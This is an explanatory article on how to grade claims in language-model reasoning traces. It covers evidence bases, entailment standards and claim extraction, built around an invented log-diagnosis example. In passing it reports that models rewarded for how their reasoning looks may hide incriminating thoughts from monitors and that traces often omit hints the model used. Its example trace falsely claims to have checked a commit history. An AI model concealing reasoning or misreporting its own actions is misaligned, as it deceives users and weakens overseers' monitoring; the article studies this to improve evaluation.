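# Grading inferences in model-written reasoning text

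## What is graded, and a worked example

A language model usually writes out some working before it answers a question with several parts. Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought or a trace, is everything the model writes before the answer, whether or not the user sees it. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide a model's run into the query (the question plus any documents that come with it), the trace and the answer.

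A grader identifies the claims in a piece of reasoning text and gives each one a label. A claim is a statement that the text presents as true, so questions, plans and suppositions are not claims. A step is one unit of a reasoning chain, usually a sentence, that adds a fact or draws a conclusion, and it can contain several claims. The grader compares each claim with an evidence base, which is the material the grader may use to judge it, such as the prompt, retrieved documents, or the record of tool calls (the searches and commands the model ran).

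The labels come with definitions, rules and examples, which together make up the rubric. A person can apply the rubric, or an automated grader can, which is a model or program that assigns the labels. A language model used this way is also called a judge. To test a grader, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct. They often report the result as a chance-corrected agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

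Graders do not always get the whole text. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that a provider may disclose a trace, a summary or neither. A grader can check the claims in a summary, but not the steps the summary leaves out.

### Who grades reasoning text, and why

Researchers who evaluate models grade reasoning text to find out where a model goes wrong. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the alerts from simulated failures in two cloud software systems and asked for the underlying fault. They had GPT-5 check 3,073 traces for sixteen kinds of reasoning failure. Failures in how a model supported a single diagnosis, such as made-up evidence or a causal link that nothing in the alerts backed, were the most frequent on average. They say earlier studies of the same task mostly scored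 the final output or collected broad human impressions.

Developers read reasoning text to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) describes such monitoring, both in training and after release, as an effective way to detect misaligned models.

Lee and Hockenmaier write that step scores can also be used to pick the best of several sampled answers, to guide a search through possible solutions, and to set the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own output. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading reasoning text during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and the text then loses its value for monitoring. The company disclosed that it had accidentally broken the policy with several released models. It found no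 clear damage but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Filtering training examples by grade probably creates a little of the same pressure, but the policy is about grading during reinforcement learning.

### What a check of the final answer misses

The cheapest check compares the final answer with a known correct one. It misses every fault that left the answer unchanged, and there are many of these. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, which found invalid reasoning behind correct answers at rates of up to 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. The models were older ones, but later work suggests why the pattern is so common. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped which steps each conclusion drew on. In the reasoning models they studied, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, and a further 6.0% fed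 into an answer that was correct anyway. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. (Language models drew most of the maps and judged the steps, with human checks on samples, so these figures are approximate.)

Factual questions show a similar pattern. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that traces with at least one wrong fact still reached the right answer 26.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, compared with 41.4% for traces whose facts were all correct. On a second set, EntityQuestions, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%. A wrong fact is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong too. Question difficulty may explain part of the gap, since harder questions could lead to both more wrong facts and more wrong answers.

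A fault in the reasoning matters even when the answer is right, partly because it can end up in training data. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that answer from retrieved documents, using pairs of better and worse attempts. When attempts were ranked by final answer alone, 19.8% of the preferred ones contained a flawed intermediate step. Using step-level scores reduced this to 10.7%. The comparison somewhat favors the step-level method, because the model that counted the flaws used the same rubric that had shaped the step scores.

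Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied what happens to such flaws as training continues. They trained six open models, none above 30 billion parameters, on knowledge questions and rewarded only the final answer. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact, according to the model they used as a checker. They took false facts from traces that had ended in a correct answer, and so would have passed a check of the answer alone. They turned each false fact into a multiple-choice question and put it to later versions of the same model. The models chose the false option more often than before, by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false facts from questions outside the training set, the rise was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the false fact later in the trace made almost no difference.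 The effect is modest, and picking a false option from a list of four is not the same as stating it unprompted, as the authors note.

### The worked example

The example is invented. A user gives a model the log of a web service and asks what caused a burst of errors. The log reads:

- 14:02 deployment of v2.3 completes
- 14:05 error rate rises from 0.2% to 6%
- 14:20 rollback
- 14:24 error rate 0.3%

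Here v2.3 is a new version of the service's software, and a rollback puts the previous version back. The model has nothing but the log and the question, and it calls no tool. It writes:

1. The deployment finished at 14:02.
2. Errors rose thirty-fold three minutes later.
3. So v2.3 probably caused them.
4. v2.3 has a memory leak.
5. I checked the commit history and it confirms this.
6. Suppose the leak is in the cache.
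7. The rollback fixed it.

A memory leak is a fault that makes a program keep memory it no longer needs. The commit history is the record of changes to the code, and a cache stores data for reuse.

If the model's final answer is that v2.3 caused the errors, and engineers later confirm it, a grader who checks only the answer will give full marks. But an engineer who reads the reasoning text may spend the afternoon looking for a memory leak, believing that the code has already shown signs of one.

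### Three questions about a claim

Yu and colleagues distinguish factuality (whether the claim is true), source faithfulness (whether the evidence supports it) and process faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer). "Faithfulness" alone is ambiguous, because Lee and Hockenmaier found that papers use it sometimes for consistency with the query and earlier steps, and sometimes for an accurate account of the model's internal process.

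A claim can be true but unsupported by the evidence, or supported but false. Suppose the model had written "An engineer received an alert at 14:06". If an engineer did but the log has no record of it, the claim would be true and unsupported. Now suppose the server's clock ran ten minutes slow. The log would fully support "The rollback came at 14:20", but the claim would be false. A grader who compares claims with an evidence base is judging support, and how well that judgment indicates truth depends on the quality of the evidence.

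Grading claims does not assess whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which is a question about what caused the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by planting hints in quiz questions, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time. Comparing the text with a log or a document could not have revealed this.

### Two judgements, and the labels they give

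For each claim, the grader makes two judgements. One is how well the evidence supports the claim. The claim is entailed if it must be true whenever the evidence is true. It is a reasonable inference if the evidence makes it likely, by the criteria's standard, but does not entail it. If it is neither, the model has guessed, invented something or contradicted the evidence.

The other judgement is whether the sentence's wording shows that its content is an inference, as "probably" and "this suggests" do. The table combines the two judgements. Its example sentences are about the same log, but the model did not write them.

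| Support from the log | Wording shows an inference | Wording states a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Entailed: "It follows that the error rate fell after 14:05." | Entailed: "The error rate fell after 14:05." |
| Likely | Marked inference: "The error rate was probably low at 14:00." | Unmarked inference: "The error rate was low at 14:00." |
| Neither | An open guess: "Perhaps an engineer received an alert at 14:06." | Falsely factual claim: "An engineer received an alert at 14:06." |

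A falsely factual claim is a guess or invention presented as an established fact, or as something the model observed or did. "Falsely" refers to the presentation, so the label would still apply if the engineer really had received the alert, because the model had no grounds for stating it. An open guess may be useless, but it does not mislead readers into taking it for a fact.

Graders are most likely to confuse an unmarked inference with a falsely factual claim, since both read as plain statements. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers that quote their sources, offers a helpful test. When a quotation doesn't fully support a claim, the judge must decide whether the claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there. Overstatements are often unmarked inferences and additions are often inventions, but not always. For example, "The error rate was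 low at 14:00" adds a time that isn't in the log, but the log makes the claim likely.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) turns a similar pair of judgements into arithmetic. The model writes each step with the passages it relies on and, optionally, a confidence *o*. A separate verifier labels the step as entailed, contradicted, not in the context or unverifiable. The method also takes the verifier's probability that the step is entailed, once with the cited passages blanked out (*p₀*) and once with the full context (*p₁*). It then compares two distances:

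required = KL(*o* ‖ *p₀*), observed = KL(*p₁* ‖ *p₀*)

where KL(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), in bits. The required distance is how far the evidence would have to move the verifier to justify the stated confidence, and the observed distance is how far it did move it. Take a step with a stated confidence of 0.95, where the passages raise the verifier's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 (invented numbers). The required distance is 1.94 bits and the observed one 0.55, so the method flags the step: the evidence helps, but not enough for that much confidence. Most reasoning text comes without such numbers, and graders have to read the confidence off the wording.

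### What makes each sentence easy or hard

Sentence 1 is very easy to grade. The log records the same event at the same time, so the grader only has to accept "finished" as equivalent to "completes".

Sentence 2 needs some arithmetic, because neither "thirty-fold" nor "three minutes" appears in the log. Six divided by 0.2 is 30, and 14:05 is three minutes after 14:02. A strict grader will notice that the log records an error *rate*, while the sentence is about errors. If traffic changed in those minutes, the number of errors did not grow thirty-fold. Graders may well disagree on whether that matters.

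The wording of sentence 3 is easy to grade because "so" and "probably" both mark an inference, but its support is harder to grade. The errors began just after the deployment and fell after the rollback, which suggests that v2.3 caused them. But the log does not rule out that another service failed at 14:05 and recovered by 14:24. Riddell and colleagues have labels for unsupported causal claims and for evidence too weak to support a diagnosis, but their one-line definitions do not specify how much evidence would be enough here.

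Sentence 7 makes much the same causal claim without "probably". The log records only that one event followed another, though the sentence is easy to misread as a report of the last two entries. The word "it" is also ambiguous. If it means the burst of errors, the log contains relevant evidence, but it could also mean the memory leak, and a rollback takes the faulty version out of service without changing its code.

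Sentence 4 is hard to grade because it sounds right. Memory leaks do cause errors in new software, and a grader who knows this may accept the claim without noticing that the log has no entry about memory. The grader also cannot show from the log that the claim is false. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on reports of cloud incidents, found that models fabricate plausible-sounding causes like this one. In one case a model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers.

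Sentence 5 contains two claims, one about what the model did and one about what it found. A grader can easily check the first against the record of tool calls, but a grader who sees only the text cannot check it and may even count the sentence as support for sentence 4. Riddell and colleagues' taxonomy has a label for a related fault, treating simulated or assumed tool outputs as factual evidence.

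Sentence 6 is awkward because only part of it is an assumption. The word "suppose" applies to where the leak is, so the location isn't put forward as true, but the phrase "the leak" relies on sentence 4 for there being a leak at all. *ReasoningFlow* has a separate category for assumptions, which it defines as premises marked as not necessarily true. Its human annotators sorted steps into the scheme's categories with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89.

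## What a claim is checked against, and how strong the support must be

Grading criteria must specify what material counts as evidence and how strongly it must support a claim. Two careful graders who settle these points differently can label the same sentence differently without either making a mistake.

### The supplied context

The simplest evidence base is the supplied context, meaning the prompt and any documents that come with it. The grader needs no outside knowledge and can fail any claim the context does not mention, such as the memory leak in sentence 4 of the worked example. This base suits summaries, questions about a document, and any task where the user has told the model to keep to the material.

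A grader who checks claims only against a given source, such as a log, will fault true statements that come from elsewhere. For example, every engineer knows that a rollback restores the previous version, but the grader would fault a model for writing this if the log does not define the word. The problem gets worse when the only source is a single reference answer. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for question answering and dialogue summaries, counts content as hallucinated when a human-verified reference answer or summary does not support it, so a correct detail that the reference leaves out is a hallucination. *Halluverse-M^3* explicitly uses "hallucination" only relative to the reference, and anyone who reports results measured this way should do the same.

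In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object to checking claims only against the provided context, because this measures whether the model follows instructions as well as whether it hallucinates. A model that adds a fact from its training after being told to use only the context has disobeyed, but it may not have made anything up.

### Context plus common knowledge

A grader who may also use common knowledge will accept the sentence about rollbacks, but it is hard to decide whose knowledge counts as common. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a text that calls ferrous sulfate heptahydrate green. A chemist can conclude that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, because these are two names for one compound, but most other people cannot. The paper therefore defines support relative to a group of readers. The criteria for the worked example could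 specify "an engineer who runs web services" as the reader, and graders without that background would need help from someone who has it.

After naming the reader, a grader must still decide how much of that reader's knowledge to admit. Korman and colleagues warn against admitting too much, which leads graders to wrongly accept claims like sentence 4. A workable limit is to admit general facts, such as what a rollback does, but require evidence from the case itself for any claim about the case. This limit suits most explanations and diagnoses, which would be unreadable if they spelled out every shared assumption.

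### Retrieved and cited sources

When a model searches the web, cites documents or answers from memory, the grader needs sources beyond the prompt. One option is to choose a trusted source in advance. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, did this with about 9,200 questions based on Cochrane reviews, in which experts summarise the medical studies on a question. They split each model's conclusion into single facts, and a judge labels every fact as supported by the review, not supported, or contradicted. Their precision score is

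precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Suppose a review supports six facts out of ten, contradicts one and does not cover the other three. The score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the review had not covered the contradicted fact, the score would be 0.6. Any set of labels should distinguish contradicted claims from those the evidence leaves open, because a reader who acts on a contradicted claim is usually worse off.

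A fixed source will not cover everything. In their main test, Jung and colleagues blocked the models' access to the Cochrane reviews, so the models had to work from other studies. If a model correctly took a fact from a study that the reviewers had left out, the judge would still label the fact not supported.

The other option is to check a claim against the source the model cites for it. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. They told the models under test to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, their automated judge looks up the source, reads the full text when necessary, and gives two verdicts. *Reference grounding* is whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation. *Content grounding* is whether the source fully supports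 what the model attributes to it. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA and writes that this set of questions covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA was designed to have answers that do not change over time, so the claim fails on content. If a model instead states a point of law correctly but gives the wrong year for the court decision, the grader has to fail the reference, and the true claim counts as a hallucination.

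The table gives failure rates for questions about research papers, as percentages of claims. The last column is the percentage of claims that cite a real source that does not fully support them, calculated by subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Real source, content not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
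| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |

Web search removed most of the bad references, but for GPT-5.2 it hardly changed the share of claims that misuse a real source. By the judge's standard, a grader who only confirmed that each source exists would have wrongly passed 46% of that model's claims.

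That standard is strict because the judge is instructed not to infer anything the source does not state and to treat partial support as failure. The content column therefore counts inventions together with overstatements and probably some reasonable inferences. The judge applies the standard fairly reliably. Two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten responses. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. These are raw percentages from a small sample in one subject. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

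A grader who relies on outside sources can also wrongly fault a claim by not reading far enough. SAFE, an earlier automated grader, works from short search-engine snippets. Fan and colleagues point out that it can mark a true claim as unsupported because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page. Looking only at outside sources causes a different error in programming answers, where a model may call a function that is defined in the supplied context and a web search for that function alone will find nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore gave the judge the whole response for programming questions. When a source won't load, their judge records a technical problem instead of a hallucination, and human graders need a similar label.

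### The record of an agent's actions

An agent is a model that acts through tools. A grader needs the full record of an agent's tool calls and their results to grade its claims about what it did. In the worked example the record is empty, so both halves of sentence 5 ("I checked the commit history and it confirms this") fail. With the record, a grader can also catch smaller misreports, such as a model writing that a test passed when running it gave an error.

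The record does not list everything the model has read, so a grader who treats it as complete can wrongly flag claims as unsupported. If the model had written "I checked the log for other deployments", the grader would find no matching tool call, even though the log was in the prompt and the model could read it without a tool. Missing or shortened entries in the record cause similar false alarms. Since long records take time to read, it makes sense to use them for claims about actions and results, and to judge other claims against the context and common knowledge.

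To judge whether the model had grounds for a claim, a grader should use only material the model had when it wrote the claim, whichever base the criteria name. If engineers publish a report next week that identifies v2.3 as the cause, the report will show that sentence 3 was true, but not that the model had good reason to write it. Answers from memory are harder to grade because nobody can list everything a model learned in training. Fan and colleagues treat a retrievable source with a matching passage as evidence that the model drew on that source. This is reasonable for a detailed quotation but less convincing for a general statement that appears in many documents.

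### Strict entailment

Once the evidence is fixed, the criteria must also state how much support a claim needs. The strictest standard accepts only claims that the evidence entails in the sense of formal logic, meaning that the claim is true in every possible situation where the evidence is true. Under this standard, the grader does not have to estimate what is likely, and no later evidence can undo the entailment.

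Ordinary language rarely meets this standard. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) point out in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that the definition assumes that words mean the same thing in every context, and that language-processing researchers have rarely, if ever, tested systems directly against it. Korman and colleagues note that "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could one day belong to another country.

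Strict entailment also allows claims that no reader would accept. Contradictory evidence strictly entails everything, because there is no possible situation in which all of it is true. If the log contained two different times for the same rollback, it would strictly entail that v2.3 has a memory leak. A grader who finds a contradiction in the evidence should flag it and set the conflicting entries aside.

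### What a reader would conclude

Dagan and colleagues wrote a looser definition for a series of research competitions on textual entailment that began in 2005. Under their definition, a text entails a statement if someone reading it would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. They assumed ordinary understanding of language and common background knowledge, and they described the definition as not yet mature.

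According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's summary of the dispute, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) wanted limits on the use of world knowledge and a clear separation between entailment and implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without stating it. Korman and colleagues give the example "Most of the passengers survived", which leads readers to conclude that some died, although it would still be true if everyone had lived.

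The best argument for this position is that a grader cannot defend or correct a verdict without knowing what kind of inference it rests on. In the worked example, readers expect a helpful writer to say so if no passengers died, so they conclude that some did. A machine log has no such writer and contains only the kinds of event that somebody set it up to record. A reader who concludes that no other service failed, because the log mentions none, is relying on an expectation that works for people's sentences but not for logs.

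Manning (2006) took the other side in *Robust Textual Inference*, describing the task as drawing conclusions from a text as a human would, with whatever common sense that requires. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that he opposed rules about which inferences people may draw, and wanted tasks that untrained annotators would find natural. The strongest argument for his view is that readers act on what they take a text to mean. Any engineer who reads the log will suspect v2.3, and criteria that rule out that suspicion don't measure anything the engineer cares about. Detailed rules may also be too much work for anyone to apply.

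The two sides agreed only on calling the task "inference" instead of "entailment". Later datasets mostly followed Manning and gave annotators light instructions. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then examined how consistent such judgements are. They took about 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. Allowing several clusters made no difference for most pairs, but when it did make a difference, it nearly always improved predictions of new people's ratings. The disagreement on those pairs is stable, so collecting more ratings will not remove it.

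This favours Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch's position for grading. Manning was describing what systems should learn to do, and a system can learn that people differ, but a grader has to give a verdict that another grader would give. The raters had little guidance, though, and trained graders with a detailed rubric might agree more often.

Korman and colleagues keep the reader in the definition, but they require that the reader would be *justified* in inferring the claim, whether or not the inference would occur to them. By this definition, "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" supports "Charles does not have an extreme fear of bathing", even though few readers would think of it.

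They also drop the words "most probably true" because of a raffle example. If John enters a million-ticket raffle, a reader is justified in inferring that he probably lost, but not that he lost, since somebody wins and there is no good reason to think it isn't John. For grading, this means that high odds can support a sentence containing "probably" without supporting the same sentence with that word removed.

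Korman and colleagues add that further text can take support away from an inference. If the log also recorded an outage at the payment provider from 14:05 to 14:23, the case against v2.3 would be much weaker. A grader therefore needs the whole evidence base, because an excerpt can make an inference look better supported than it is. Their definition is weakest at the word "justified", which they explain roughly as reasonable given what the reader knows, because two graders can also disagree about what is reasonable.

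### Attribution to identified sources

Rashkin and colleagues proposed a test for text that relies on named sources. A claim passes if a reader who understands it in context could truthfully say "According to this source" and then repeat the claim. The source itself does not have to be right. Fan and colleagues use a content check that is close to this test in practice, though they make the ban on inference explicit.

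The argument for the test is that readers expect to find a cited claim in the source. A doctor who follows a reference to a guideline expects to find the recommendation itself, not just grounds for a sensible inference. But the test works poorly for conclusions, because people ask a model to reason when the sources do not state the answer. "According to the log, v2.3 probably caused the errors" misreports the log even if the inference is good.

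### Graded judgements

Graders can also score how strongly a claim is supported instead of passing or failing it. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 25 to 30 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each of 210 everyday inferences, such as the step from "There was an accident on the highway" to "Traffic was worse than usual".

The averages were very stable. When new groups of 30 people rated a sample of 30 inferences, their average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher. Individual ratings varied much more. People mostly agreed about inferences that were very likely or very unlikely, and they spread out over those in between. There was not a single inference that they closely agreed was of medium likelihood. (Models, by contrast, rarely gave medium ratings at all.)

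So a panel can give a reproducible score where one grader cannot, and a pass mark near the middle of the scale falls where people differ most. It is uncertain whether this holds for diagnoses. Sentences 3 and 7 are both about causes, and Kamath and colleagues left out causal inferences because earlier research had found that people judge causal likelihood in complicated ways.

### Where the verdict changes

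The table applies these standards to three sentences of the worked example. The evidence base is the log plus the general knowledge of an engineer who runs web services. In sentence 7, "it" means the burst of errors.

| Standard | 2. "Errors rose thirty-fold three minutes later." | 3. "So v2.3 probably caused them." | 7. "The rollback fixed it." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | Fails if read literally | Fails | Fails |
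| A reader would infer that it is most likely true | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A reader would be justified in inferring it | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| "According to the log, ..." | Borderline | Fails | Fails |
| Graded judgement | Near the top | Above the middle, with a wide spread | Above the middle, with a wide spread |

Besides the mismatch between errors and error rate, sentence 2 fails strict entailment because the log's figures are probably rounded. The 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the 6% anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 22-fold to 43-fold. No engineer would object to the sentence because of this rounding. The sentence can pass if the rubric defines "errors" as "error rate" and allows graders to accept the log's rounding. The attribution verdict depends on whether the rubric counts simple arithmetic as restating the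 source.

The result for sentence 3 depends on whether the criteria allow inference at all. The word "probably" does not help under strict entailment, because the probability of the cause depends on how often bursts like this one have other causes, which cannot be determined from the log.

The two reader-based standards differ on sentence 7. It passes Dagan and colleagues' test because an engineer would think it most likely true. Under Korman and colleagues' version, the grader must decide whether the log justifies the flat statement. The timing of the rollback is some evidence, but other explanations remain possible. A grader who assesses support and wording separately can avoid this dispute by recording the support as "likely" and labelling the sentence an unmarked inference. If "it" in sentence 7 means the memory leak, the sentence fails under every standard.

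### Choosing a standard by the cost of errors

Every standard lets some false claims through and faults some true ones, so the choice depends on which error costs more. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true given the evidence, *A* the cost of passing a false claim and *F* the cost of faulting a true one. Passing the claim costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and faulting it costs *pF*. Passing is cheaper when

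*p* > *A* / (*A* + *F*)

Suppose an engineer will act on the model's diagnosis without checking it. A false cause wastes four hours, and wrongly faulting a true one adds twenty minutes of checking. The threshold is 240 / (240 + 20), or about 0.92, and the log probably doesn't support sentence 7 that strongly. If the engineer only wants a list of causes to look into, a wrong entry wastes twenty minutes and leaving out a correct one wastes four hours. The threshold then falls to about 0.08, and weakly supported suggestions are worth keeping as long as the model words them as suggestions. A word like "probably" can lower *A* in the same way, because a reader who sees it is more likely to check before acting.

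Graders can seldom estimate *p* this finely, but a rough threshold is enough to choose a standard:

- For citations, quotations and reports of the model's own actions, use the attribution test, with the cited source or the tool record as evidence. Readers rely on these without checking, and stating them accurately costs the model little.
- For conclusions that somebody will act on directly, ask whether a reader with the right background would be justified in drawing them as worded.
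- For suggestions that somebody will check first, ask only whether the evidence makes them worth checking.
- Keep strict entailment for mathematics, code and formal rules, where one exception makes the claim false.

If the threshold comes out near the middle of the scale, have several people grade each claim and use their average.

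## Dividing reasoning text into claims

The standards above apply to one claim at a time, but a sentence of reasoning text can contain several claims or none. Graders therefore have to choose what unit to score, and different choices produce different error rates even when the graders agree completely about the evidence.

### The unit of grading

A grader can score the whole trace, each sentence, each step or each claim. The table shows the scores for the worked example under each option. Anything that is at least likely given the log passes. The only claims that fail are the memory leak in sentence 4 and both halves of sentence 5.

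| Unit | Verdicts needed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Step | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Claim | 8 | 3 | 38% |

There are six steps because sentence 6 neither adds a fact nor draws a conclusion. There are eight claims because sentences 2 and 5 contain two each and sentence 6 adds none.

A verdict on the whole trace shows that something is wrong but not where. One fault is enough to fail a trace, so nearly all long traces fail, and the failure rate barely distinguishes careful models from careless ones. Scoring each sentence locates the fault, and software can easily find where sentences begin and end. But sentence 5 would fail as a whole even if the model had checked the commit history and only misreported what it found. Steps are the natural unit for working out which conclusions depend on which. Grading single claims locates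 errors most precisely but takes the most work.

Knowing when to stop dividing is also hard. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that a claim about California banning plastic bags can be broken down until one of the pieces is "California exists". Small pieces like this are usually true, so they lower the error rate. If a grader divided sentence 2 into four claims instead of two, the failure rate in the worked example would drop from 38% to 30% without any change in the text.

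Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and got between 7,475 and 29,036 claims, or about 19 to 73 per answer, depending on the method. Error rates per claim are therefore comparable only when they use the same extraction method. Each claim also has to be checked separately against the evidence, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn that this work compounds in long reasoning.

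Larger claims have a different problem, which Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, illustrate with a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the sentence is one claim and only the year is wrong, the whole claim fails. If a grader splits off the population figure, it loses the year and the exclusion that a checker needs to verify it. Liu and colleagues keep a core fact with its qualifiers attached, and count the core and each qualifier as one unit:

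score = supported units / total units

If the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3 instead of 0. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, this score differed from the human score by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for a method that marks the whole claim wrong. Both methods used the same large open model. The gain is small, and the comparison favours counting small facts because the human score was also calculated as a share of small facts.

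Partial credit works for dates and places because the writer still asserted the core fact. It doesn't work for "if" clauses, because someone who writes "If the leak is in the cache, memory use will grow" has not asserted the core fact, that memory use will grow.

For most purposes, it is best to grade individual claims and record each claim's sentence number, so that results can also be reported by sentence. On very long traces, it may only be practical to grade whole sentences.

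### How claims are extracted

Most current methods derive from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. FActScore uses a language model to break an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and the score is the share of these facts that the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues note that a short answer can get an inflated score because it makes few claims. VeriScore, published by Song and colleagues in 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and keeps each claim's details of time and place.

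Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify is an example of a later method. Software splits the text into sentences, then a language model processes them in three stages.

1. *Selection.* The model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, looking at up to five sentences on either side. It removes the uncheckable parts. For example, it cuts "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about a neutron star and keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second. The model does this three times, and the sentence goes forward if at least two attempts find checkable content.
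2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If readers who saw the context would probably agree on the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise it drops the sentence.
3. *Decomposition.* The model splits the sentence into claims that make sense alone. It puts context it has added in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can see which words were not in the original.

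Sentence 2 of the worked example would become something like "The error rate [of the web service] rose thirty-fold" and "The rise came three minutes after the deployment [of v2.3]". Sentence 7 might produce no claims, because its "it" is ambiguous. A fact-checker who wants clean claims can reasonably drop that sentence, but a grader of reasoning text should keep it and record that its meaning is unclear, because an engineer will still read it.

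To decide how much context a claim needs, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest checking it twice, once as extracted and once with all the missing context restored. The missing context matters if the verdict changes. For example, a checker might judge "John Smith supports government regulations" false after finding that he opposes rules on healthcare, although the original sentence was about a podcast on electric vehicles.

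They also measured how often extraction goes wrong. The table shows the share of claims that the source text entails and the share of checkable details that the claims capture (coverage). SAFE and DnD are other methods from 2024.

| Method | Claims extracted | Sentences yielding a claim | Claims entailed by the text | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40.4% | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58.3% | 99.0% | 87.6% |
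| SAFE | 24,185 | 98.7% | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 96.5% | 89.1% | 92.2% |

About one in nine of the claims DnD extracts does not follow from the text it came from. When such a claim is graded as wrong, the extractor's mistake is counted against the model. VeriScore rarely makes that mistake, but it leaves out almost half of the checkable detail, so any errors there go ungraded.

The best entailment figures may be slightly too high. GPT-4o both extracted and checked the claims, and in a sample of 80 it wrongly passed three. The answers were also ordinary prose based on web searches, and such prose probably contains fewer suppositions and reversals than reasoning text.

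### When extraction loses "probably" or "if"

The most damaging error when extracting claims from reasoning text is dropping the words that show how the writer meant a statement. The table shows the effect on two sentences from the worked example.

| Sentence | Faulty extraction | Resulting label | Correct extraction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. "So v2.3 probably caused them." | "v2.3 caused the errors." | Unmarked inference | "v2.3 probably caused the errors." | Marked inference |
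| 6. "Suppose the leak is in the cache." | "The leak is in the cache." | Falsely factual claim | No claim about the location | None |

In both rows, the grader judged the extracted sentence correctly, so checking the grader's judgments will not reveal the problem. Finding it requires comparing the extracted claims with the original text.

People make this error too. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) cites a 2001 study by Horn, who found that scientists often leave out hedges when they paraphrase claims from the literature. Metropolitansky and Larson do not report how often language models drop hedges. Their entailment check should catch many cases, since "probably caused" does not entail "caused".

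Claimify's selection stage creates the opposite problem, because its instructions treat speculation and interpretation as uncheckable. Their examples of sentences to discard include "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" and "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person". An extractor with these instructions could well discard sentence 3, which contains the trace's main conclusion. Anyone using a fact-checking prompt on reasoning text should remove those exclusions.

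A test from Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, helps to explain why some splits are safe and others aren't. They measure the information in a statement φ as

*I*(φ) = −log₂(share of possible situations in which φ is true)

A split is safe if the piece carries less information than the whole. Two statements A and B can be true or false in four combinations. "A and B" is true in one of the four and carries 2 bits, while A alone is true in two and carries 1 bit, so taking A out of "A and B" is safe. "A or B" is true in three of the four and carries only 0.42 bits, so taking A out of it adds information the writer never gave.

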